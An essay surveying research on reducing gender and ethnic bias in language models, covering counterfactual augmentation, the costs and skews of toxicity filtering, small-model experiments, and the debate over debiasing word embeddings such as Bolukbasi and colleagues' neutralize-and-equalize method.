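Counterfactual augmentation leaves the original text alone and adds to it. For every sentence that contains a gendered word, a program adds a copy with the gender swapped, so that "she is a nurse" gains the companion "he is a nurse". Suppose that some context *c* occurs $n_f(c)$ times with a female word and $n_m(c)$ times with a male one. After augmentation, the counts are

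$$n_f'(c)=n_m'(c)=n_f(c)+n_m(c)$$

The method makes the two genders equally frequent in every context, whatever the proportions were before. It doesn't require anyone to judge which sentences are prejudiced, which is a great advantage over filtering. But it treats definitions and stereotypes alike, so it also produces sentences about men giving birth, and it can't remove associations that come from sentences without gendered words.

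Ethnic groups have no single opposite to swap in, so perturbation augmentation has a language model replace a reference to a person with another chosen at random from a list. When Trhlik and colleagues applied it to their corpus, it changed 84.9% of the passages, mostly by altering gender. The new gender was non-binary in 27.9% of all passages, female in 26.8% and male in 24.2%. These proportions result from a decision to give every entry on the list the same chance and do not match any population, so this method also has a target that somebody chose.

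### How a good filter goes wrong

Imagine a corpus of 10 billion documents, 1% of them prejudiced, and a filter that catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. That would be an excellent filter. The classifier that Rathi and Radford built to recognise medical text, a far clearer category than prejudice, still disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. The results for the imaginary filter are:

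| | Prejudiced documents | Innocent documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95 million | 99 million |
| Kept | 5 million | 9,801 million |

The filter again removes more innocent documents than prejudiced ones, because innocent documents are so much more common. It still does much of what the developer wants, cutting the share of prejudiced documents from 1% to about 0.05% while removing only 1% of the innocent text.

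Changing the filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold that flags fewer documents might catch only 70% of the prejudiced ones and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. It would remove 9.9 million unprejudiced documents instead of 99 million, but leave 30 million prejudiced ones. Deleting a fixed 5%, as Apertus's developers did, would remove 500 million documents from this corpus, at least 400 million of them unprejudiced.

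The 5 million prejudiced documents that remain could matter more than their small share suggests, since models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French because a few of the English documents its developers had selected contained French phrases.

Losing 99 million innocent documents would do little harm if the losses were spread evenly across subjects, but they may be concentrated in text about particular groups. Suppose 20 million innocent documents mention some minority, and the filter flags a fifth of them because the group's name often appears in insults. The filter would then remove 20% of the innocent text about the group, even though those 4 million documents make up only about 4% of its false alarms.

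### Whose text the filters remove

C4's blocklist had this effect on African American English, and Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found similar harm to minority dialects and to text that mentions minorities. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether it is a general property of filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. Each filter removed the following shares of the mentions:

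| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
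| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. These filters reduce women's share of mentions fairly consistently, but the effect is much smaller than the imbalance already in web text. Women received 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered text, and C4's word list, the harshest of the first five filters, would lower this to about 21.2%.

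The losses are concentrated in certain occupations, however. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, though this was not among the five most common occupations before filtering. Post-colonial women who worked as models were also unusually likely to be removed. A developer who wants to exclude pornography may be content with the first result, but both results show that an average over all women can hide a large effect on some of them. The method counts only people with a Wikipedia page, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat text on ordinary people.

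The last two filters in the table are meant to select well-written text, but they raise the proportion of harmful sentences, which some developers may expect them to lower. The one trained on pages shared on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a developer who replaces one classifier with another also changes which sentences count as harmful, probably without intending to.

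A larger audit followed in June 2026. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a finished model. Besides named people, they searched for general words for genders and nationalities. "Epistemic injustice" is a philosophers' term for wronging people as sources of knowledge, for instance by not letting them be heard. These are the shares of sentences that C4's word list and the three guardrails flagged:

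| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These percentages are based only on sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, which does not mean that it removes 77% of all web text about them. The figures are good evidence that sexual vocabulary triggers the filters more often for some groups than for others, but weaker evidence of how much text each group loses. The list also flagged 99.3% of the sentences in the set that mention Central Americans, but a few repetitive websites might be responsible, because a region needed only 50 sentences to be included in the comparison.

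The audit also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and they would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. One such sentence, from music criticism, describes how poorly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman singing about sex. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general, and two students cannot represent the public.

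The annotators marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services. A more accurate classifier would not settle such cases, because the annotators saw harm in both keeping and removing the text.

### What altered text does to a model

Training a large model several times to compare filters would be extremely expensive, so Trhlik and colleagues used a small one. They trained it on 100 million words of speech to children, subtitles, books and Wikipedia, about as many words as a child hears by age 13. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard language model from 2018.

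They measured bias with two collections of test sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each item pairs a stereotyped version of a sentence with an anti-stereotyped one. The score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so an unbiased model scores 50.

Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues inspected 200 of these and agreed with the vast majority of the labels. They then trained one model on a corpus without the toxic sentences, and another on a corpus in which Llama had rewritten them. They discarded the 0.42% of the sentences that Llama could not clean up.

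Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at grammar and general knowledge. Rewriting them made the model slightly better at those tasks but reduced bias surprisingly little. The team suspects that Llama's own style and biases entered the corpus. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction was to preserve each sentence's meaning, which includes any stereotype it expresses. A rewriter that turns "women are too stupid to drive" into "women often find driving difficult" has followed the instruction but kept the association between women and bad driving.

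Models that are better at language generally also show more bias on these tests, with a correlation of 0.75 between performance and bias across 16 standard models. Deleting any text might therefore lower the bias score just by making the model less competent. To check this, the team deleted an equal number of harmless sentences from a third model's training text. Performance fell as much as before, but bias did not, which suggests that the toxic sentences had contributed to the stereotypes.

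Trhlik and colleagues tested augmentation in the same way. Adding gender-swapped copies made the corpus 59% larger. The model learned more slowly at first, but with longer training it nearly caught up with the original model and showed clearly less bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction in bias came from the swapping. The result held in repeat runs with four different random starting points. Perturbation augmentation lowered bias further and slightly improved performance, which is consistent with an earlier experiment on a much larger model.

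This is the most direct evidence that altering text changes what a model learns about social groups, but the experiment was tiny. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has more than 100,000 times as many words as the one used here. The tests cover only stereotypes that somebody wrote down in English, and Trhlik and colleagues note that such scores correlate only weakly with how models behave in real tasks. The models they tested fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, which others should then check on large ones.

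### Removing a topic and removing an attitude

Filtering can be very effective at a larger scale when it targets a body of knowledge. Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine without reducing their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons.

The researchers filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each text. In one version, the model still saw those tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced them in the text. An article on farming that mentions a disease could therefore stay in the corpus without the model learning to predict its medical phrases.

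When medical tokens were hidden, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed. The method also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones.

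Rathi and Radford think their results will probably extend to "fuzzy" characteristics, such as a model's character. Two obstacles make this less certain for prejudice.

One obstacle to filtering out prejudice is that, unlike medicine, it has no vocabulary of its own for a classifier to mark. A developer could stop a model from learning to predict gendered pronouns near the names of occupations, which filtering whole documents can't do. But part of the association would survive, as it does after balancing the pronouns in a corpus.

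The second obstacle emerged when Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models that had medical tokens hidden from them in training learned this better than the unfiltered model, although earlier studies had found that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the unfamiliarity of medical terms, which lets a filtered model simply separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. Toxic sentences mostly use words that also appear in harmless ones, so that shortcut is not available. The same must be true of most prejudiced sentences.

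### The case for leaving the text unfiltered

Some researchers doubt that developers should filter at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters. They measured loss, which is high when a model predicts text badly. With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it gave the best, beating all five filters in their smallest sample of 670 million tokens. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were shuffled into random order.

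Mohri and colleagues project that, for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text passed through one common filter at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training runs, which they put at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations.

A German experiment seems to contradict Mohri and colleagues. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. A model trained on a random sample of German web text averaged 34.4% on a set of knowledge and language tests, while one trained on about 3.6 passes through a strictly filtered 28 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Scale can explain most of the conflict. The first model made only one pass through its sample, which contained about a quarter of the available documents. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues,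 a model with a billion parameters needed about ten passes through their largest sample before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. The German models were still at the stage where both teams would expect filtering to help.

Neither experiment measured bias, and the filters they tested select for language and quality, not toxicity. A low loss means that a model predicts text well, and a model that predicts prejudiced writers well has learned their prejudices. Mohri and colleagues also name an exception to their rule, which is false statements that look like normal text. Random junk does little harm because a large model can learn to keep it apart from normal text, but a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will probably learn that. A politely worded stereotype is much more like the false statement than the junk.

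Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make an argument that does concern harmful text. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions in its internal space. Li and colleagues measure how entangled concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. A value near 0 means that the concept's direction barely overlaps with any other concept's, and a value near 1 means that changing the concept will also change something else. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and they became less so as the team added examples of them. Toxicity might be similarly hard to isolate if it is rare in a filtered corpus.

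To test this, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 25%, the models produced more toxic text, but simple classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately in their internal activity. The team then steered the models away from toxicity as they generated text. With steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, though the benefit reversed when the share became too high.

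C4 is an unusual baseline for this comparison because its blocklist left few examples of the listed words in any context, harmless or not. The improvement might therefore come from training on the words themselves rather than on the abuse. An experiment that added harmless documents containing the same words could distinguish the two explanations.

Toxic training text made the untreated model worse in the experiments of both Li and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues tested for stereotypes straight after training, while Li and colleagues tested for toxic language after also correcting the model with steering. A developer who releases a model that others can modify may prefer the filtered version, because users can switch the steering off. The argument from rarity gives little reason to keep sexist text in a corpus, because associations between gender and work are already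 among the most common things in training text.

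## The case for correcting learned representations

Filtering and augmentation change the text before training. Researchers who favour correcting representations instead remove chosen associations from already trained vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first full case for this in 2016. Much of their argument depends on how often people reuse the same vectors.

### One source for many systems

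Most developers download ready-made word embeddings and build them into other programs instead of training their own. By 2016 researchers were using embeddings to rank documents, match questions, parse CVs and judge whether a text is favourable. A stereotype in the embeddings can therefore end up in programs whose makers never looked for it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical web search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the names. Word vectors improve the search because they connect "PhD student" with "graduate research assistant". But they also place computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so the search engine would rank a page for John above an otherwise identical page for Mary. The effect on any one search might be slight, but it would always make the women harder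 to find.

In July 2017, a developer of ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, demonstrated the problem with a working program in the tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The developer trained a classifier on the GloVe vectors of words from a published list of positive and negative terms, and it classified 95% of unseen words correctly. The program scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, and the same sentence with "Mexican" scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, and "My name is Shaniqua" scored -0.47. The classifier was trained only on ordinary words of praise and criticism, so the low score for "Shaniqua" must have come from the vectors.

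The developer repeated the test with word2vec and with ConceptNet's own vectors, which include a correction based on the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The F-value in the table compares the variation in scores between four ethnic groups of names with the variation inside each group, so a lower value means less bias:

| Vectors | Accuracy on words | F-value for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
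| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet, corrected | 97.5% | 3.8 |

The tutorial concludes that "there is no trade-off" between accuracy and fairness. That is too strong, because ConceptNet's vectors also draw on its database and might have been more accurate without the correction. The table does show that changing only the vectors can make a program less biased. Luminoso, which uses ConceptNet in its products, later said that the word "de-biasing" is an overstatement, since a system can pick up prejudice at other stages. The company tries only to stop the embeddings from being one of the sources. It also corrects for the large amount of pornography on the web, which gives ordinary words for people associations they rarely have elsewhere.

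### Biased text that returns to the corpus

Models that write text can do further harm. Bender and colleagues expect readers who belong to a stereotyped group to suffer psychologically, and other readers to absorb the stereotype and perhaps act on it. Even text without abusive words can stereotype people. A writer who calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" presents women as childish without using any word a blocklist would catch. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that even compliments can do damage. Women may be disadvantaged if a word such as "attractive" becomes more closely associated with them and "professional" becomes less so. Bender and colleagues consider the harm especially pernicious when biased vectors feed a classifier, because usually neither the user nor the people being classified can see it.

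They also predict a feedback loop, in which people publish what a model writes, crawlers collect it, and the next model trains on it. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in a corpus are "she", a model trained on it writes "she" 95% of the time, and its output makes up a fifth of the next corpus. If human writers have not changed, the new share will be 91%:

$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 95\%=91\%$$

The loop can matter even if the model exaggerates nothing. If human writers have meanwhile moved to 70% and the model still writes 90%, the next corpus will have 74%. Bender and colleagues call this kind of effect "value-lock", where technology built on old text holds back a change in usage. Models now train on the output of other models, including the 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for Trinity Large. How quickly stereotypes would grow this way depends on how much models amplify them.

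One objection is that the vectors merely reflect society, so reformers should work on society instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that computer systems are part of society and increasingly rely on embeddings, so correcting them could help in a small way. At the very least, they argue, engineers should not accidentally make matters worse. Their answer seems fair, since correcting vectors does not prevent anyone from working for equal pay. They concede that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" may be useful information in some applications, but given the risk of amplifying bias, they recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use corrected vectors as far as possible.

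### Finding the gender direction

Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, had already tried a simple form of correction. He trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, then removed the "he" minus "she" and "man" minus "woman" directions from every vector. Before this correction, the 20 words nearest to "she" included "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards they included "he", "guy" and "professor". "Guy" rose from 1,826th nearest to about sixth.

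Schmidt wanted to see what language would look like without any patterns of gender, so he could treat all words alike. A search engine or translation program still has to distinguish mothers from fathers. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore had to separate the words that are gendered by definition from the rest. Using dictionary definitions and their own judgement, they listed 218 gendered words among the 26,377 in their main experiments. A classifier trained on this list picked out 6,449 gendered words from the full vocabulary of 3 million. When in doubt, the researchers treated a word as neutral. They counted all clothing words as neutral, for instance, because people of every gender wear every kind of garment.

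The next step is to find the direction in the space that represents gender. A single pair of words is unreliable for this. "Man" can also be a verb or an exclamation, and lawmakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". For each pair $D_i$ they took the average vector $\mu_i$ and subtracted it from both words, which leaves only what distinguishes them. They then combined these remainders in a matrix:

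$$C=\sum_i\sum_{w\in D_i}\frac{(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}}{|D_i|}$$

The gender direction *g* is the vector of length 1 for which $g^{\top}Cg$ is largest. It is the first principal component, the direction along which the paired words differ most. It accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs, far more than any other direction, so a single line through the space captures much of what the pairs have in common.

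With *g* in hand, one can measure how far a set *N* of supposedly neutral words leans towards either gender:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^c$$

The number *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0, any lean counts as 1, and at *c* = 1, the measure is the average size of the lean. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained 0.08 with *c* = 1. Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only moderately. "Homemaker" and the other occupations at the two ends of the list lean much further.

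Bias can also appear between two neutral words. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" lean towards women. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the gender component from both words, leaving $w_\perp$ and $v_\perp$, and calculate how much the similarity falls:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\cos(w_\perp,v_\perp)}{w\cdot v}$$

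For "receptionist" and "softball" the answer was 67%.

### Neutralize, equalize or soften

The correction takes two steps, which can be shown with two-dimensional vectors. The first number in each vector stands for gender, so *g* is (1, 0), and the second stands for everything else. "She" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (-0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity of two words is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

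Neutralizing subtracts a word's gender component and stretches what is left back to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The gender component of "nurse" is 0.6. Subtracting it gives (0, 0.8), which stretches to (0, 1). The similarities change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "she" | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
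| "nurse" and "he" | 0.6 × (-0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 | 0 × (-0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

The direct bias of "nurse" falls from 0.6 to 0. "She" and "he" keep their gender components because they are gendered by definition.

Neutralizing is enough here only because "she" and "he" are mirror images. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse". Suppose "female" is (0.8, 0.6) and "male" is (0.28, 0.96). Neutralized "nurse" then has a similarity of 0.6 to "female" and 0.96 to "male", so it now appears to lean towards men.

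Equalizing corrects this. For a set *E* of words that should differ only in gender, take their average $\mu$ and remove its gender component $\mu_g$ to get $\nu=\mu-\mu_g$. Each word *w* in the set, with gender component $w_g$, then becomes

$$w'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\lVert w_g-\mu_g\rVert}$$

The words now have the same non-gender part $\nu$ and lie at equal distances on either side of neutral. In the example, $\nu$ is (0, 0.78), "female" becomes roughly (0.63, 0.78) and "male" roughly (-0.63, 0.78). The similarity of "nurse" to each is 0.78.

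After both steps, every neutralized word is exactly as close to one member of an equalized pair as to the other. The price is that equalizing also removes legitimate differences, such as the legal use of "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a gentler alternative, softening, which looks for a single transformation *T* of the whole space that minimizes

$$\lVert (TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert (TN)^{\top}(TB)\rVert_F^2$$

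*W* contains all the word vectors, *N* contains the neutral ones, and *B* is the gender direction. The first term grows when similarities between words change, and the second grows when neutral words still lean towards a gender. $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. A very large value would remove the lean completely, as neutralizing does.

Current software still includes the method. *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a Python package that applies the same subtraction to the vectors a language model computes for whole sentences. The user supplies pairs of words to define the direction.

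### A theorem about the training text

Balancing the pronouns in a corpus means deleting true sentences or inventing new ones. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, under certain conditions, removing a direction from the word vectors is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. This suggests that correcting the vectors can sometimes achieve the same result without changing the text.

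Their proof applies to embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec, which in effect compress a table *M* of how strongly each word goes with each neighbour. They define a word *w* as unbiased with respect to "she" and "he" if its two entries in the table are equal. When the compression loses nothing, each entry is the product of a word vector and a neighbour vector, and under a further assumption each neighbour vector $c$ is the same multiple $\lambda$ of the corresponding word vector. Then

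$$M_{w,\text{she}}-M_{w,\text{he}}=w\cdot(c_{\text{she}}-c_{\text{he}})=\lambda\,w\cdot(\text{she}-\text{he})$$

Removing the direction "she" minus "he" from *w* makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries become equal. The 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 of them with "she", would then affect the vector as if the two pronouns were equally common beside "nurse".

The theorem does not cover the 2016 algorithm exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues require developers to remove every direction that the chosen pairs define, not just the principal component, and to leave the vectors at their original lengths. Real embeddings also lose information, since a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce a whole row of the table. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policewoman" over "policeman". This may be why other researchers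 could still sort corrected words by gender.

### How the corrected vectors performed

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their correction by having a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he". It scored each pair of words by how closely the step from one to the other matched the direction of the step from "she" to "he", ignoring pairs too far apart to be related. Ten American crowd workers then judged whether each analogy made sense and whether it reflected a stereotype. Before the correction, a majority considered 29 of the analogies (19%) stereotyped, including "sewing" and "carpentry". After neutralizing and equalizing, the share was 6%, while the number of sensible analogies, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. Softening removed fewer stereotypes.

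The fall from 19% to 6% confirms that the algorithm did what its designers intended, but it is weak evidence that the stereotypes are gone, because the test could hardly have had another result. Once two words have no gender component, the step between them has none either, so it can't run parallel to the step from "she" to "he". The pair "sewing" and "carpentry" could not appear on the new list, even if their vectors still had other things in common with women and men. All nine of the remaining stereotyped analogies contain a word that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated as gendered by definition, such as "ballerina", "diva" or "maid".

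Their checks on usefulness are more informative. They ran two standard tests of whether related words have similar vectors, and a third of ordinary analogies:

| | Similarity test RG | Similarity test WS | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Neutralized and equalized | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Softened | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The scores hardly changed, which is consistent with the correction removing only one direction out of 300. But the tests were designed to measure general quality, so they may not reveal the loss of information about men's and women's occupations.

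### Whether analogies exaggerate the bias

The most famous evidence for the whole position is that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that this result depends on a rule in the software. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the standard program looks for the word *d* with the highest value of

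$$\cos(d,\text{woman})-\cos(d,\text{man})+\cos(d,\text{doctor})$$

The best answer is often "doctor" itself, but the program is not allowed to return any word in the question. It returns the next-best answer instead, which is "gynecologist" when the question uses "man" and "woman", and "nurse" when it uses "he" and "she". When Nissim and colleagues lifted the restriction, the answer in both cases was "doctor", and the answer to the famous question about the computer programmer was "computer programmer".

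This does not prove that the vectors are fair, because without the restriction the program tends to repeat a word from the question whether or not gender is relevant. It also gives "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Neither "doctor" nor the earlier answer, "nurse", is therefore good evidence of whether the vectors are prejudiced.

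The formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their 150 analogies leaves less to the choice of question, but it has two settings of its own. One is the number of words in the vocabulary and the other is the greatest distance allowed between the two words of a pair. Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to X":

| Vocabulary | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1.0 | Distance 1.2 |
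|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |

The original settings were 50,000 and 1.0. Even "gynecologist" is ambiguous, since it may reflect the sex of the patients rather than the doctors. Expectations can also mislead researchers. Nissim and colleagues found that a team studying racial bias had accidentally run its questions backwards and still reported analogies that seemed to confirm the prejudice it was looking for.

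Ethayarajh and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Word Embedding Association Test. If each list contains only one word, the effect size is always 2 or -2, however small the real difference. The test then rates "door" as more male than "curtain" if the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "man" and "woman". Caliskan and colleagues used much longer lists and found similar results in two corpora, so this flaw is unlikely to explain their findings. But the test also works properly only if the attribute words are about equally common, and unequal frequencies may have inflated some of their figures.

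Nissim and colleagues still maintain that embeddings contain human biases, and evidence that doesn't rely on analogies supports them. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers how stereotyped each occupation was, and the answers correlated at 0.51 with the occupations' positions along the line from "she" to "he". Those positions in the Google News vectors also correlated at 0.81 with the positions in a set of GloVe vectors from the web. The analogies are best treated as illustrations that overstate a real pattern.

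### Whether a repair reaches the finished system

This position is attractive mainly because a model would need only one repair, but that repair has to survive what later developers do to the model. Many of them fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether biases from the original training carry over. They found that reducing bias in the original model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. The original training still mattered, since simply changing how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not work on a pre-trained model.

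Other results on fine-tuning are mixed. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that the bias of BERT models after fine-tuning stayed mostly stable whatever changes the researchers had made beforehand. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers first trained a model on one or more tasks with an added penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without the penalty. They report that some of the benefit carried over. Training with the penalty changed how the model performed a task, which may have helped the benefit last.

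Many people now use a language model without fine-tuning it, leaving its learned parameters unchanged and giving it written instructions, called a prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists six earlier studies that found no correlation between a model's biases before and after fine-tuning, but reports a strong correlation when models are prompted instead. The researchers tested Mistral, Falcon and Llama on sentences that mention two occupations, asking which one a pronoun referred to. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple found correlations of at least 0.94 for gender on the same kind of task, and of at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion when models answered questions. They also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

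These correlations make sense because a prompt changes the model's input but not its stored associations. They strengthen the argument for correcting the model, at least where people use it through prompts. But they show only that biased models remain biased. To show that correcting a model also reduces bias in its prompted responses, researchers would have to correct one and measure its bias on the same tasks again. The Apple team says only that correction "may prevent" the bias from spreading.

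### The moral argument

The case that Bolukbasi and colleagues and their supporters make can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned representations contain prejudices about social groups. (Empirical, once people agree on which associations are prejudices.)
2. Systems built on these representations pass the prejudices on and so harm people. (Empirical.)
3. Correcting the representations reduces the harm. (Empirical.)
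4. The correction costs little, and no other remedy would do as well. (Empirical, though weighing the costs also takes moral judgement.)
5. People who distribute a widely used tool ought to reduce the harm it does when they can do so at little cost and have no better remedy. (Moral.)
6. Therefore, developers ought to correct representations before they distribute them.

Few people would reject the moral premise outright. Schmidt defended something close to it in 2016, writing that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation program should be free of bias. He thought that telling engineers to consult ethicists before changing an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. But his example is easy because everyone knows what a job-recommendation program is for, whereas the maker of a general-purpose embedding does not know whether the next user will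 be an employer or a historian.

There is good evidence that harmful associations exist, but less evidence that they have harmed people, because the search engine was hypothetical and the sentiment classifier was a demonstration. Most of the disagreement concerns the third and fourth premises. The conclusion does not follow if a correction only hides a prejudice, if it destroys information that someone needs, or if developers could prevent the same harm by controlling what a system does with its vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues admit that the original vectors may be better for some applications, so their recommendation is best read as a default for developers who cannot foresee every use of their work.

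## The case for leaving learned representations alone

Other researchers would by default leave the vectors as training produced them. They think a model of language should reflect language as people use it, including their prejudices, because anyone who studies the model or builds on it may need that information.

### Is bias meaning?

The oldest argument for this position is in the draft paper that introduced the WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, count any regularity that a program learns from data as a bias. Their argument against changing the vectors runs roughly as follows:

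1. An embedding learns what words mean only from regularities in how people use them.
2. Prejudices are some of these regularities, and nothing in the counts marks them as different from the rest.
3. Removing a prejudice from the vectors therefore removes part of what the embedding has learned about the words.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that "bias is meaning" and that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". The second claim is easier to support. The team compared the vectors for 50 occupations with American labour statistics for 2015. The more strongly an occupation's word was associated with female words, the larger the share of its workers who were women, with a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. Such associations would help a historian study old job advertisements but do harm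 in software that judges applicants, so they want remedies tailored to each application.

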